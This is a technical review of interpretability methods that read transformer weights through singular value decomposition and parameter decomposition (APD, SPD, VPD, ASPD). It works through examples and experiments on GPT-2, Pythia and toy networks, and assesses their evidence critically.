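Theorem 2 covers features that are only roughly even. In it, Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X), where E_X measures the departure from evenness, and both E_X and its counterpart E_Y are assumed to have a size below 1/2. (The size of a matrix here is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length one.) If both have size e, the theorem defines τ = 4e² + 4e and shows that the sine of the angle between singular vector and feature is less than τ/(1 − τ), provided τ is below 1. A sine can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when τ is below 1/2, which requires e to be less than about 0.11. In the example with names and capitals, e is 0.6, so the theorem does not apply.

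GPT-2 is far outside this range. Franco and colleagues estimated its unevenness from sparse autoencoders, using the 24,576 dictionary directions for each layer as stand-ins for features. They estimated the size of E_X at between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. At 55, a single direction accounts for about 7% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.13% if it were spread evenly over 768 dimensions. The stand-ins may be poor, but the estimates would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred for the theorem to cover GPT-2.

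The evidence for strongly uneven features is therefore another toy experiment. The researchers froze 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along one random direction by amounts that matched the GPT-2 range, and trained only the head, on four pairs. They then compared each feature with the closest singular vector. The average cosine was above 0.75 even near the top of the range. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X raised the average considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts.

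In ten dimensions, a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular directions, so much of the match indicated by a cosine of 0.75 would occur by chance. The test also started from perpendicular features of interest and stretched them along a single direction, while a real model could be uneven in many directions. Among 64 singular vectors in 768 dimensions, chance matches would be much weaker, so a cosine of 0.75 would be strong evidence, but measuring it would require knowing GPT-2's features.

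### Splitting an attention score

Franco and colleagues therefore looked for an effect of alignment that they could observe in a language model without knowing its features. Each singular term of a QK matrix adds σ(u·r)(v·s) to the head's score. If each feature pair that the head responds to lies along one pair of singular vectors, and only a few of those features are present, only a few terms in the sum should be large. They call this sparse attention decomposition.

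A head attends to a token when that token's score is higher than the others', so the absolute score is less important than the difference. The researchers use relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. It splits in the same way. They replace s with d, the attended token's vector minus the average of the other tokens' vectors. A made-up head with four singular terms shows the calculation:

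| Strength σ | u·r | v·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The relative attention is 6.5, and nearly all of it comes from one term. Franco and colleagues measure this concentration with a score S, the square of the terms' average absolute value divided by the average of their squares. S is 1 when all terms have the same size and 1/n when only one of n is nonzero. Here S is 0.40, and the minimum with four terms is 0.25. They also count how many terms, starting with the largest, it takes to reach the total. Here it takes two, because 6.0 is less than 6.5 and 6.0 + 0.8 is more.

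In the toy network, the contributions became concentrated during training, but only for tokens that contained features the head responded to. A term's contribution was also larger when the corresponding features were stronger in the input. The researchers then gave one prompt to Pythia-160M, a small language model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In the prompt, Simon and Andrew are at a restaurant and Simon gives a basketball to someone, so the next word should be "Andrew". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case, and earlier work had identified twelve heads in Pythia that take part in it.

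Early in Pythia's training, contributions were spread over many singular terms. By the end, many of the twelve heads, though not all, got most of their relative attention from a few terms. Averaged over the heads, S fell during training much as it had in the toy network, and one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. The researchers found similarly small counts for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2, using 128 prompts with different names, objects and word orders.

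The fall in S during training must depend on where the singular vectors point relative to the activations, because S no longer fell when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the u's and the v's while keeping the singular values. They ran this test to rule out an explanation unrelated to features, in which a QK matrix has a few very large singular values and so a few terms dominate every score.

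The rotation test uses a rotated matrix, which no longer computes the head's scores. A closer comparison would be with other exact ways to split the original score. A head computes that score as the dot product of a 64-number query and a 64-number key, and applying the same rotation to both changes all 64 contributions without changing their sum. If the contributions from these other splits were just as concentrated, concentration would give no reason to prefer the SVD. Franco and colleagues do not report that comparison.

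The small counts are also weaker evidence than the fall in S. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so fewer of the largest ones are needed to reach the total. If 64 contributions were independent random numbers centred on zero, and their total happened to be positive, the largest three or four would typically be enough. Heads that attend strongly should have larger totals than this, which makes a count of one or two stronger evidence, but the researchers give no comparison counts for rotated vectors. Cancellation doesn't affect S, because S ignores the signs.

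A score can be concentrated even when the singular vector does not match a feature. In the example with names and capitals, the trained matrix has rank one, so its entire score comes from one term, but the singular vector has a cosine of only 0.8 with the feature. The cosine would be even lower if the features overlapped more. Concentration is expected whenever a head has a few separate detectors, whether or not they point along the features they detect. The Pythia and GPT-2 results are good evidence that singular vectors often pick out the part of an activation that a head responds to, but they are less informative about how the model represents the information in that activation.

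### Weak directions with large effects

In several of Pythia's heads, the largest contributions came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. Franco and colleagues cite this as further evidence that a few large singular values cannot explain the concentration. Millidge and Black read only the few dozen strongest singular vectors, as did Miyashita. A similar cut-off in these heads could discard the terms that determine where the head attends.

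A term's contribution is the product of its strength and two dot products, and the weights fix only the strength. In the made-up head, the weakest term has a sixteenth of the strength of the strongest one but contributes more than seven times as much. Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect cases like this. If a feature lies along a direction in which activations vary a great deal, Σ_X⁻¹ shrinks it, and a small singular value is enough for the head to respond to it. A small singular value is also enough if the feature's vector is long. A large singular value may mean only that the head has to amplify a weak signal.

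However, the result does not fit the toy network very well. In the toy network, the strongest singular vectors belonged to the feature pairs with the largest target scores, because the features had similar lengths and were spread fairly evenly. In Pythia, a singular vector's strength does not match its contribution, so at least one of those conditions probably fails. This is another reason to be careful about applying the toy result to language models.

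Weak directions matter in other matrices too. In *Spectral filters dark signals and attention sinks*, Cancedda divided the singular vectors of the embedding and unembedding matrices into bands by strength and removed some bands from the model's intermediate vectors. The weakest band carried the signals behind attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive heavy attention from many other tokens regardless of what they mean. The model still predicted well after losing sizeable parts of the embedding's spectrum, as long as the sinks survived. Examining only the strongest directions of an unembedding would miss this function.

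### Fitting a mask to a task

If a singular direction's strength is a poor guide to its importance, one alternative is to judge importance by the model's behaviour on a task. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) did this in *Beyond Components* for all of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, to see whether a head that earlier researchers had treated as a single unit contained several functions along different singular directions.

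They began by absorbing the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, into the matrices. With inputs written as rows, a layer computes xW + b. Putting a 1 in front of x and placing b as an extra row on top of W gives the same result with one matrix:

```
xW + b  =  [1, x] | b |
                  | W |
```

The same trick turns the QK matrix, the OV matrix and both MLP matrices into augmented matrices, which the researchers then decomposed with the SVD. The constant 1 in [1, x] is a convention. Using [10, x] and dividing b by ten would give the same outputs but, in general, different singular vectors.

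Each singular direction then gets a mask value m between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the direction alone. For OV and MLP matrices, lower values replace the direction's normal input with its input from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and calls for a different answer:

Σₖ (mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x_corrupt) σₖuₖvₖᵀ

For QK matrices, a low mask value weakens the term. The researchers froze the model's weights and trained only the masks. They minimized the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. The penalty pushes a mask value towards zero unless its direction helps reproduce the original predictions.

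They fitted separate masks for three tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, and gender-pronoun. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence about an event lasting from 1314 to 13– with a later year. In the gender-pronoun task, it completes a tag question about a named person with "he" or "she".

| Task | Share of directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
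|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masks gave a much lower divergence than keeping either the strongest directions or random ones. In the indirect-object task, they were also highest in heads that earlier research had linked to the task, and low elsewhere. This agreement is useful independent evidence because the training procedure did not use information about which heads those were. The low exact-match score on the greater-than task is harder to reconcile with the researchers' description of the impact as minimal. However, many years count as correct in that task, so a masked model could pick a different valid one.

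The result means that roughly 9% of GPT-2 small's singular directions are enough to carry the information that distinguishes a prompt from its corrupted version. It doesn't mean that GPT-2 can perform the task with only those directions. The OV and MLP directions that the mask drops still operate on activations from the corrupted prompt, so they can supply whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the knowledge that a name should come next. The kept directions are also numerous. The model's augmented matrices have about 37,000 singular directions in total, so 8.7% is about 3,200, and the gender-pronoun mask keeps about 1,200. These counts include every direction with a mask value above 0.01.

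Ahmad and colleagues give a striking example from the gender-pronoun task. The strongest singular direction of the OV matrix in head 7 of layer 11 has a token list that begins "herself", "Her", "her", and a singular value of 22.07. The mask reduces it almost to zero. Multiplying strength by average activation shows why:

| Direction | Singular value | Top tokens | Average output, "he" prompts | Average output, "she" prompts | Mask |
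|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, strongest | 22.07 | herself, Her, her | 16.7 | 17.1 | 0.00001 |
| Layer 10, head 9, strongest | 9.15 | her, she, She | −2.5 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 9, head 7, second | 8.87 | His, his, He | 1.0 | −4.0 | 1.00 |

The direction in layer 11 writes nearly the same amount whether the person is a man or a woman, so it carries almost no information about gender on this task. Yet a reader with only the weights would have picked it as the most important gender direction in the table. This mismatch is the best argument for testing singular vectors on activations before interpreting them.

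The direction may still have a function. It writes a large amount in both contexts, and the mask could drop it with little effect because the corrupted prompt supplied about the same amount. Setting it to zero instead might well change the predictions. It might also matter for another task. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that what they find is "highly dependent on the used dataset".

A mask can also drop a direction because other directions have the same effect. In the greater-than task, one QK term of head 1 in layer 9 gave its highest score to the end-year token on 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask value was close to zero. Another term in the same head did so on only 72.7% of prompts and kept a mask value of 1. The penalty favors removing redundant directions, so a direction with a low mask value may still help the original model.

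A high mask value does not establish that a singular direction is the right unit, because the masks can scale singular directions but not rotate them. If the network used a mixture of five singular directions as one step, the mask would have to keep all five, and each might then receive its own label. The researchers list this restriction among their limitations, along with the lack of a formal justification for assuming that singular directions are causal units. They could test that assumption by fitting the same kind of mask to other exact decompositions of the same matrices, such as an MLP's neurons or random combinations of its singular directions. If the singular directions reached a given divergence with far fewer pieces, that would be evidence for them. Showing that a fitted mask outperforms the strongest singular directions, or random ones, is mostly evidence that fitting the mask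 helps.

The same question applies to their labels for individual directions in head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work called a name mover because it copies names. The strongest QK term gives a very high score to the first token of any text. The seventh separates names, which score 3.5 on average, from actions such as "went" and "gave", which score −4.4. The 28th responds to names, usually more at their first mention than at later ones, and has the highest mask value of the three, 0.97. These clear patterns support the idea that a head can do several things, but they only describe when a term is active on prompts built from a few templates.

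The researchers also intervened on the gender directions. On "he" prompts, they replaced each direction's activation with its average on "she" prompts and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They did the reverse on "she" prompts, and repeated the test with the change multiplied by factors of up to 20. They measured the gap between the two pronouns, defined as the score of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one.

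| Multiplier | Gap on "he" prompts | Flipped to "she" | Gap on "she" prompts | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues report that the intervention flips predictions with perfect accuracy, but this is true only after amplification. The unamplified row is the informative one, because the values swapped in are ones the model itself produces. In that row, the directions account for much of the difference between "he" and "she", enough to reverse the prediction on most masculine prompts but very few feminine ones. At higher multipliers, the researchers add a large vector that points towards one pronoun immediately before the output. With enough amplification, any direction with the right token list would change the answer,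 whatever its role in the original computation.

### Tracing why a head attended

A mask needs a dataset and a training run for every task. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use singular vectors to explain why an attention head attends to a particular token in a single prompt, with one pass through the model. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions.

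Franco and Crovella start from the split of relative attention and select the fewest singular terms whose contributions reach the total. In the made-up head, those are the terms that contribute 6.0 and 0.8. They then split each selected term among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream. Suppose an earlier head wrote 3.5 of the weakest term's u·r value of 4.0. That head accounts for 0.5 × 3.5 × 3.0 = 5.25 of the relative attention. They divide the whole total this way and again keep the fewest components whose contributions reach it. Repeating the procedure on the heads they find gives a circuit, a map of which components influenced which.

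This arithmetic works with relative attention even though the softmax makes attention a nonlinear function of the scores. If a token receives more than an equal share of attention, its score must be above the average, so its relative attention must be positive. Removing terms that add up to at least the token's relative attention leaves zero or less, and the token can then receive no more than an equal share. In the made-up head, removing the two selected terms leaves −0.3.

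This guarantee holds for any exact way of splitting the score, including by the head's 64 query and key coordinates. It therefore shows that the selected directions were causal for the attention, but not that they are features or that the SVD was the right way to find them. The SVD can shorten the list of directions. Franco and Crovella report on their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, that the sets of selected directions are consistently small. They also find that removing the signals changes the model's performance but barely changes the direction of the residual vectors, so the effect comes from a precise edit rather than general damage. The resulting circuits perform about as well as those from other methods, which usually need comparisons with altered prompts.

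In GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, the method also revealed signals that the researchers had not been looking for. Many heads use these signals, which the researchers call control signals, to send their attention to a sink.

Like a sparse mask, the smallest sufficient set is not always a full explanation. If either of two signals would be enough to attract the head's attention, the procedure can return one and leave out the other. It can also include components that contribute on a particular prompt but play no regular part. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces a refined version of the method whose circuits are much less noisy, without any loss of causal effect on attention, so some of what the earlier version found was unnecessary even though it satisfied the guarantee. The refined version's signals can often be described briefly in plain language,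 and people can then check those descriptions on new prompts.

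## The case for mechanisms larger than one matrix

The masks that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 could weaken a singular direction but could not rotate it or join it to part of another matrix. Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions by learning the components together with the masks. Braun and colleagues, who introduced this approach in 2025, think that starting with the SVD of a single matrix means choosing the wrong unit of analysis.

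Braun and colleagues base their argument on training. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at once, regardless of which matrix they belong to. If a network learns a fact by changing a few neurons in layer 3 and a few more in layer 7, the natural description of what it learned includes the changes in both layers. They therefore write all the weights as one long vector and look for mechanisms among vectors of the same length, most of whose entries may be zero.

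Examining individual weights instead doesn't help much. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an automated procedure explained only 5–9% of the nonzero weights in two ordinary transformers, compared with 17–35% in two transformers with sparse weights.

### Defining a mechanism by removal

Braun and colleagues identify a network's mechanisms by what can be removed without changing its output on a given input. Removing a mechanism should change the output only on inputs where the network uses it. For example, removing the stored fact that the sky is blue should affect only inputs where the network uses that fact.

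Which decomposition is better by this criterion depends on the data. Take the earlier 2×2 matrix, which an engineer built from two jobs, one for each input. If the inputs come on one at a time, computing the output takes only one job but both singular terms. If the inputs always come on together, either equal or opposite, it takes both jobs but only one singular term, which is the sum term for (1, 1) and the difference term for (1, −1). The SVD is then the better decomposition, even though the matrix is the same.

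The criterion also depends on the output. The second job writes only to the second output coordinate, so if later layers did not use that coordinate, the job would be unnecessary on every input.

| | SVD of one matrix | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles | Required among read directions and among write directions | Not required |
| Number of terms | At most the rank | Can exceed the rank |
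| Information used | The matrix | The weights, sample inputs and the network's outputs |
| Extent of a term | One matrix | One matrix or several |

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Many sets of vectors add up to a network's weights. To choose among them, Braun and colleagues look for the shortest description of what the network does. They want each vector, or component, to be as simple as possible, and the network to need as few components as possible on any one input. Without the simplicity requirement, a researcher could treat the entire network as one component.

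Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate components and repeats four steps:

1. Add up the components and penalize the squared difference between the sum and the network's weights.
2. Estimate how much each component matters on each input. Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients. If g is the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, removing a component P changes that output by roughly −g·P.
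3. Keep the components with the highest estimates, about k per input, and run the network with only their sum as its weights. Penalize any difference from the original output. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also penalize differences in hidden activations, since a different computation could produce the same output.
4. Penalize the singular values of the matrices in each active component, raised to a power between 0 and 1. This favors components that involve few matrices and have low rank in each.

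APD therefore uses the SVD only to measure how simple a component is, and it finds the components themselves through training.

### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In the smallest version, W compresses five features into two dimensions. Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and the five columns point to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers take the true components to be five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

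An SVD cannot return five components because W has rank two. For a perfectly regular pentagon with columns of length one, both singular values are √2.5, about 1.58. One valid pair of read directions is (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20) and (0, 0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60). The first mixes all five features and the second mixes four. Because the singular values are equal, any rotation of this pair is equally valid. A trained pentagon would be slightly irregular, and that irregularity would determine the pair for reasons unrelated to any one feature.

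Removing pieces shows the difference. Suppose that only the second feature is present, with strength 1, and that every bias is −0.31. The network's estimates of the five features are then:

| Weights used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the column for feature 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the first singular term | 0 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
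| Without the second singular term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network works without the other four columns. Removing the first singular term makes its output indicate a feature that is absent, and removing the second makes it fail to detect the feature that is present.

APD recovered the five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, although the recovered columns were about 11% too short. Training was brittle in this small network, and the researchers had to change how they computed the attributions to get this result. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, where an SVD has at most ten terms, the average cosine similarity was 0.996.

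Braun and colleagues argue that the columns are the network's mechanisms because they add up to W, have rank one, and are needed only when their own feature is present. APD optimizes for these three properties, so recovering the columns shows that the optimization works, but it is weaker evidence that the properties define a mechanism in networks nobody understands yet.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

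APD has practical problems too. A researcher has to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses on a typical input. APD estimates each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Each component also takes up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that uses fewer computing resources and needs neither k nor gradient estimates of importance.

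SPD writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ, which they call subcomponents. There can be more of these than the matrix's rank. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network takes the value v·x and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

The subcomponent stays at full strength if g is 1, but the mask can be anything from 0 to 1 if g is 0. Training penalizes differences between the outputs of the masked and original networks, which raises g for subcomponents that are necessary for matching the original output. A separate penalty on g lowers it for the others. As in APD, the subcomponents must also add up to the original weights.

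Random masking is a stricter test than complete removal. Suppose one piece adds 10 to a score and another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so removing them together would not show that either is important. Random masks almost always weaken the two by different amounts, which changes the score, so SPD has to mark both as important.

On the pentagon, SPD started with 20 subcomponents and ended with five of any real size. These matched the columns of W in direction, with an average cosine of 1.000, and almost exactly in length. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the network. SPD again found the five columns of W, and it split the identity matrix into two subcomponents, which the network needed on almost every input, rather than one for each feature that passed through. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods can keep dividing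 such a step into narrower pieces as their dictionaries grow, a problem known as feature splitting.

### One function across two layers

To test mechanisms that span matrices, Braun and colleagues trained networks to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. Each function uses several neurons, which it shares with other functions. One version has all 50 neurons in a single MLP, and another has 25 in each of two consecutive MLPs.

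In the two-MLP network, APD found components that used neurons from both layers to compute one function, or in some cases two. The SVD of either input matrix has at most 25 terms, too few to give each of the 100 functions its own, and no term can contain the half of a function that lies in the other matrix.

Braun and colleagues tested the components of the single-MLP version by deleting half of them at random. The error rose little unless the deleted half included components for the active inputs, in which case it rose a great deal. Some components also carried part of a second function, so deleting them raised the error when that function's input was active.

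SPD gave similar results for two MLPs and also handled a network with three, which APD could not. The results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed. Each SPD subcomponent lies in one matrix, so the researchers had to group subcomponents across layers afterwards. This was easy because they knew which functions the network had learned. In a language model, researchers would have to work out the grouping without that knowledge.

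### The unexplained output matrix

In the single-MLP network, SPD splits the input matrix W_in into 100 pieces, one per function. It also splits the output matrix W_out into 50 pieces, but all of them are important on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one component of rank 50.

Critics argue that the decomposition explains W_in, the easy matrix, but not W_out, the interesting one. W_in reads the 100 inputs from a 1,000-dimensional stream in which their directions are linearly independent, so 100 rank-one pieces can separate them exactly. W_out has to return the results of 100 functions from only 50 neurons.

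Defenders of SPD reply that W_out may have no separate parts to find. They argue that when a network computes many functions with few neurons, reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise, and applying one linear map to all the neurons is usually about the best it can do. If the network does that, a good decomposition should return one map. They concede that this network is a poorer test than they had hoped, because it probably does not perform computation in superposition.

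The reply is coherent, but when a network needs a block of weights on every input, the removal criterion gives no basis for choosing particular directions inside the block. Any 50 rank-one pieces with the right sum would satisfy it equally well, including the 50 singular terms of W_out.

The two methods also give different results for this matrix. APD split W_out into 100 components that roughly matched the functions, a result Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen k. SPD produced a similar split when they set the importance penalty too high, which they later traced to a mathematical error that allowed negative importance values.

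*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the disagreement over W_out as estimation error and report that SPD matches the original network more closely. But they did not know beforehand whether W_out contained one mechanism or 100, so the matrix cannot be an independent test of either method.

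### A whole language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. They liken VPD to an SVD that can split a matrix into more pieces than its rank and chooses the pieces by their effects later in the network.

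VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds an adversary, an optimization procedure that searches for the masks that change the output most. The adversary can weaken only components that the method has marked as unimportant. Such a strict test might be necessary because a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate component for every training example. Each component would reproduce the network's output on its own example and count as unimportant on all the others. If researchers kept only the important component each time, the decomposition would look perfect, even though it would have no connection to how the network works. It would fail once the masks left some of the other components partly switched on.

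The same requirement should allow researchers to combine explanations. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, running the network with both sets together should still give nearly the right output on each input.

VPD found 9,972 subcomponents that were ever measurably important, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. The 24 matrices have up to 18,432 singular terms in total, so VPD ended up with fewer working pieces than an SVD would, though it was free to use more. In layer 1, it found only 15 in the query matrix, which can have up to 768 singular terms. According to VPD, the model can do without nearly all of that matrix on practically any input.

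Many of these pieces have recognizable roles. One in layer 1 responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". To test whether editing a piece could change the model, the researchers took one from layer 2 that is active at the start of emoticons and added the unembedding vector for "o" to its write direction. The model became more likely to complete an emoticon with "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they deliberately chose a favorable case.

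When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In transcoders, which are trained stand-ins for MLP layers, the number of dictionary elements in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count of subcomponents is good evidence against feature splitting, but two runs could use the same number and still divide the weights differently.

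VPD reproduces the model less well when it uses only the subcomponents it rates as important. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, but the gap is smaller than that percentage suggests because late training brings only small improvements. Still, the model evidently gets some benefit from weights that VPD rates as unimportant.

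The adversary finds a more serious problem. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after searches of different lengths:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The method is motivated by a definition of a mechanism under which removing any combination of unimportant pieces should leave the output nearly unchanged, but some combinations change it completely. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects from interference weights, the unwanted overlaps between mechanisms. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals a researcher might realistically make. They have not established how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model,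 and they expect a better method could achieve considerably more robustness.

### The rank-one assumption

SPD and VPD make every piece rank one, which keeps it simple in one sense but doesn't guarantee that it is a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. Two rank-one mechanisms can also add up to a rank-one matrix if they share a read or write direction.

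The importance penalty alone does not favor separating such mechanisms. A piece that is important on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of 1,000, and splitting it into two pieces that are each important on 500 different tokens leaves the total unchanged. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses n, roughly n·log₂(1 + n). The split lowers this added penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970. The researchers do not claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they say that the field has no general one.

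A mechanism can also be larger than one rank-one subcomponent. VPD has a clustering step that groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position, but the researchers rarely used it because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own. The step can therefore miss an attention mechanism that uses its query subcomponent at one position and its key subcomponent at another.

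As a result, the evidence from the language model mostly concerns pieces of single matrices. The attention pieces usually span several heads. The researchers also trace connections between layers, but they do not recover a full set of mechanisms that extend across matrices. The direct demonstrations of such mechanisms still come from the toy networks.

VPD also depends on mechanisms being inactive some of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues say it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. It can still find a mechanism that is almost always active. In layer 1, for example, it found two pieces that help heads attend to the previous token, and these are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

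The main comparisons are between VPD and transcoders, which VPD often matches or beats. Comparing VPD with singular terms would better test whether the SVD is the wrong starting point. Researchers could train the same kind of masks on the singular terms of the same 24 matrices, then count how many terms the model needs at each position to reach the same loss.

### Backup mechanisms

Parameter decomposition shares a weakness with the masks that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to singular directions, because it also looks for the fewest important pieces. If a network stores a fact in two places and either copy is enough, the method can mark one copy as important and the other as removable, even though the original network uses both.

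*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests this with a small attention network designed to contain redundant mechanisms. The decomposition left many of them in the remainder, the part of the weights that the method treats as always removable. Of two further decompositions, one appeared to capture all the relevant computation, while the other showed preliminary signs of the same omission. The researchers expect this problem when several mechanisms raise the same softmax output and that output is already high.

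An incomplete list can still help explain how a network can produce an answer. Using one to delete a capability is riskier, because a copy that isn't on the list could keep the capability working.

### Single matrices in larger models

The largest model researchers have applied these methods to is Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one of its attention output matrices, and one MLP matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. VPD's 67-million-parameter model is still the largest that researchers have decomposed in full, except for its embedding and unembedding.

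Cao and colleagues use activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a matrix. Their method, ASPD, learns the weight pieces together with features of the activations. Each piece is tied to one feature and is active only when that feature is present, with about 32 pieces active per token. The features are trained to reconstruct the activations, and the active pieces are trained to reconstruct the matrix's output. The training signal therefore comes from close to the matrix, whereas in SPD and VPD it comes from a piece's effect on the final output, possibly dozens of layers later.

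To test interpretability, Cao and colleagues gave a language-model judge four texts on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 20% with VPD's, the same rate as guessing. VPD's pieces were also much more redundant. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD improved it, but not to ASPD's level. Cao and colleagues developed ASPD, which competes with VPD, and VPD's developers might have tuned VPD better, but the results are a reason to doubt that VPD will work on large models without further changes.

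ASPD gives up a lot to work at this scale. Cao and colleagues tried requiring the pieces to add up to the weights and to remain separately removable, but dropped both requirements after finding mixed or negative effects. An ASPD piece can therefore be readable and useful for editing without meeting Braun and colleagues' original definition of a mechanism. ASPD also decomposes each matrix separately and connects the pieces only afterwards, by checking whether one writes along a direction that another reads.

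## Are the singular vectors determined by what the network computes?

Anyone who labels a singular vector assumes that the network's computation uniquely determines that vector. This assumption can fail in two unrelated ways. The matrix may not determine its own singular vectors, because some of its singular values are equal or nearly equal. Even if it does, the network might compute exactly the same thing with a different matrix that has different singular vectors.

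### Terms of nearly equal strength

If two terms have the same singular value σ, they contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) to the matrix. Rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ within theirs by the same angle, leaves this sum unchanged, so the matrix determines the two planes but no particular directions within them.

Trained weight matrices almost never have exactly equal singular values, but close ones cause a similar problem. For example, the leading left and right singular vectors of the 2×2 diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.99) are both (1, 0). Changing both zeros in the matrix to 0.01 turns these vectors by about 32°, to (0.85, 0.53). The same change to diag(1, 0.5) turns them by only about 1°.

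A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972 limits how far the vectors can turn. Suppose that W changes to W + E. Let ‖E‖ be the greatest length that E can give to a vector of length one, and let δ be the gap between the largest singular value of W and the second largest of W + E. If δ is positive, the angle θ by which the strongest read or write direction turns satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ.

A vector can turn far only if the change is large compared with the gap between its strength and the others. In both examples, ‖E‖ is 0.01. For diag(1, 0.99), δ is about 0.016 and the bound is 38°. For diag(1, 0.5), δ is about 0.5 and the bound is 1.15°, almost exactly the true angle. Franco and colleagues use this theorem to prove their result about roughly even features, taking E to be the unevenness.

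A version of the bound also covers groups of vectors. If several strengths are close to one another but far from all the others, the space that their vectors span is stable even though the individual vectors are not. It could then be sound to label the whole space but not each vector separately.

In 2022, a commenter raised this problem under Millidge and Black's post about GPT-2. In the post's plot of one OV matrix's singular values, nearly all the values appeared to be either about 10 or about 0. If so, the singular vectors would be thoroughly mixed, and only the space they span would mean anything. Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because the matrix has only 64 nonzero singular values, and the drop to almost zero after the 64th hid the differences among them. He replotted the first 64, which fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and said that none was close enough to its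 neighbours to be likely to cause the instability.

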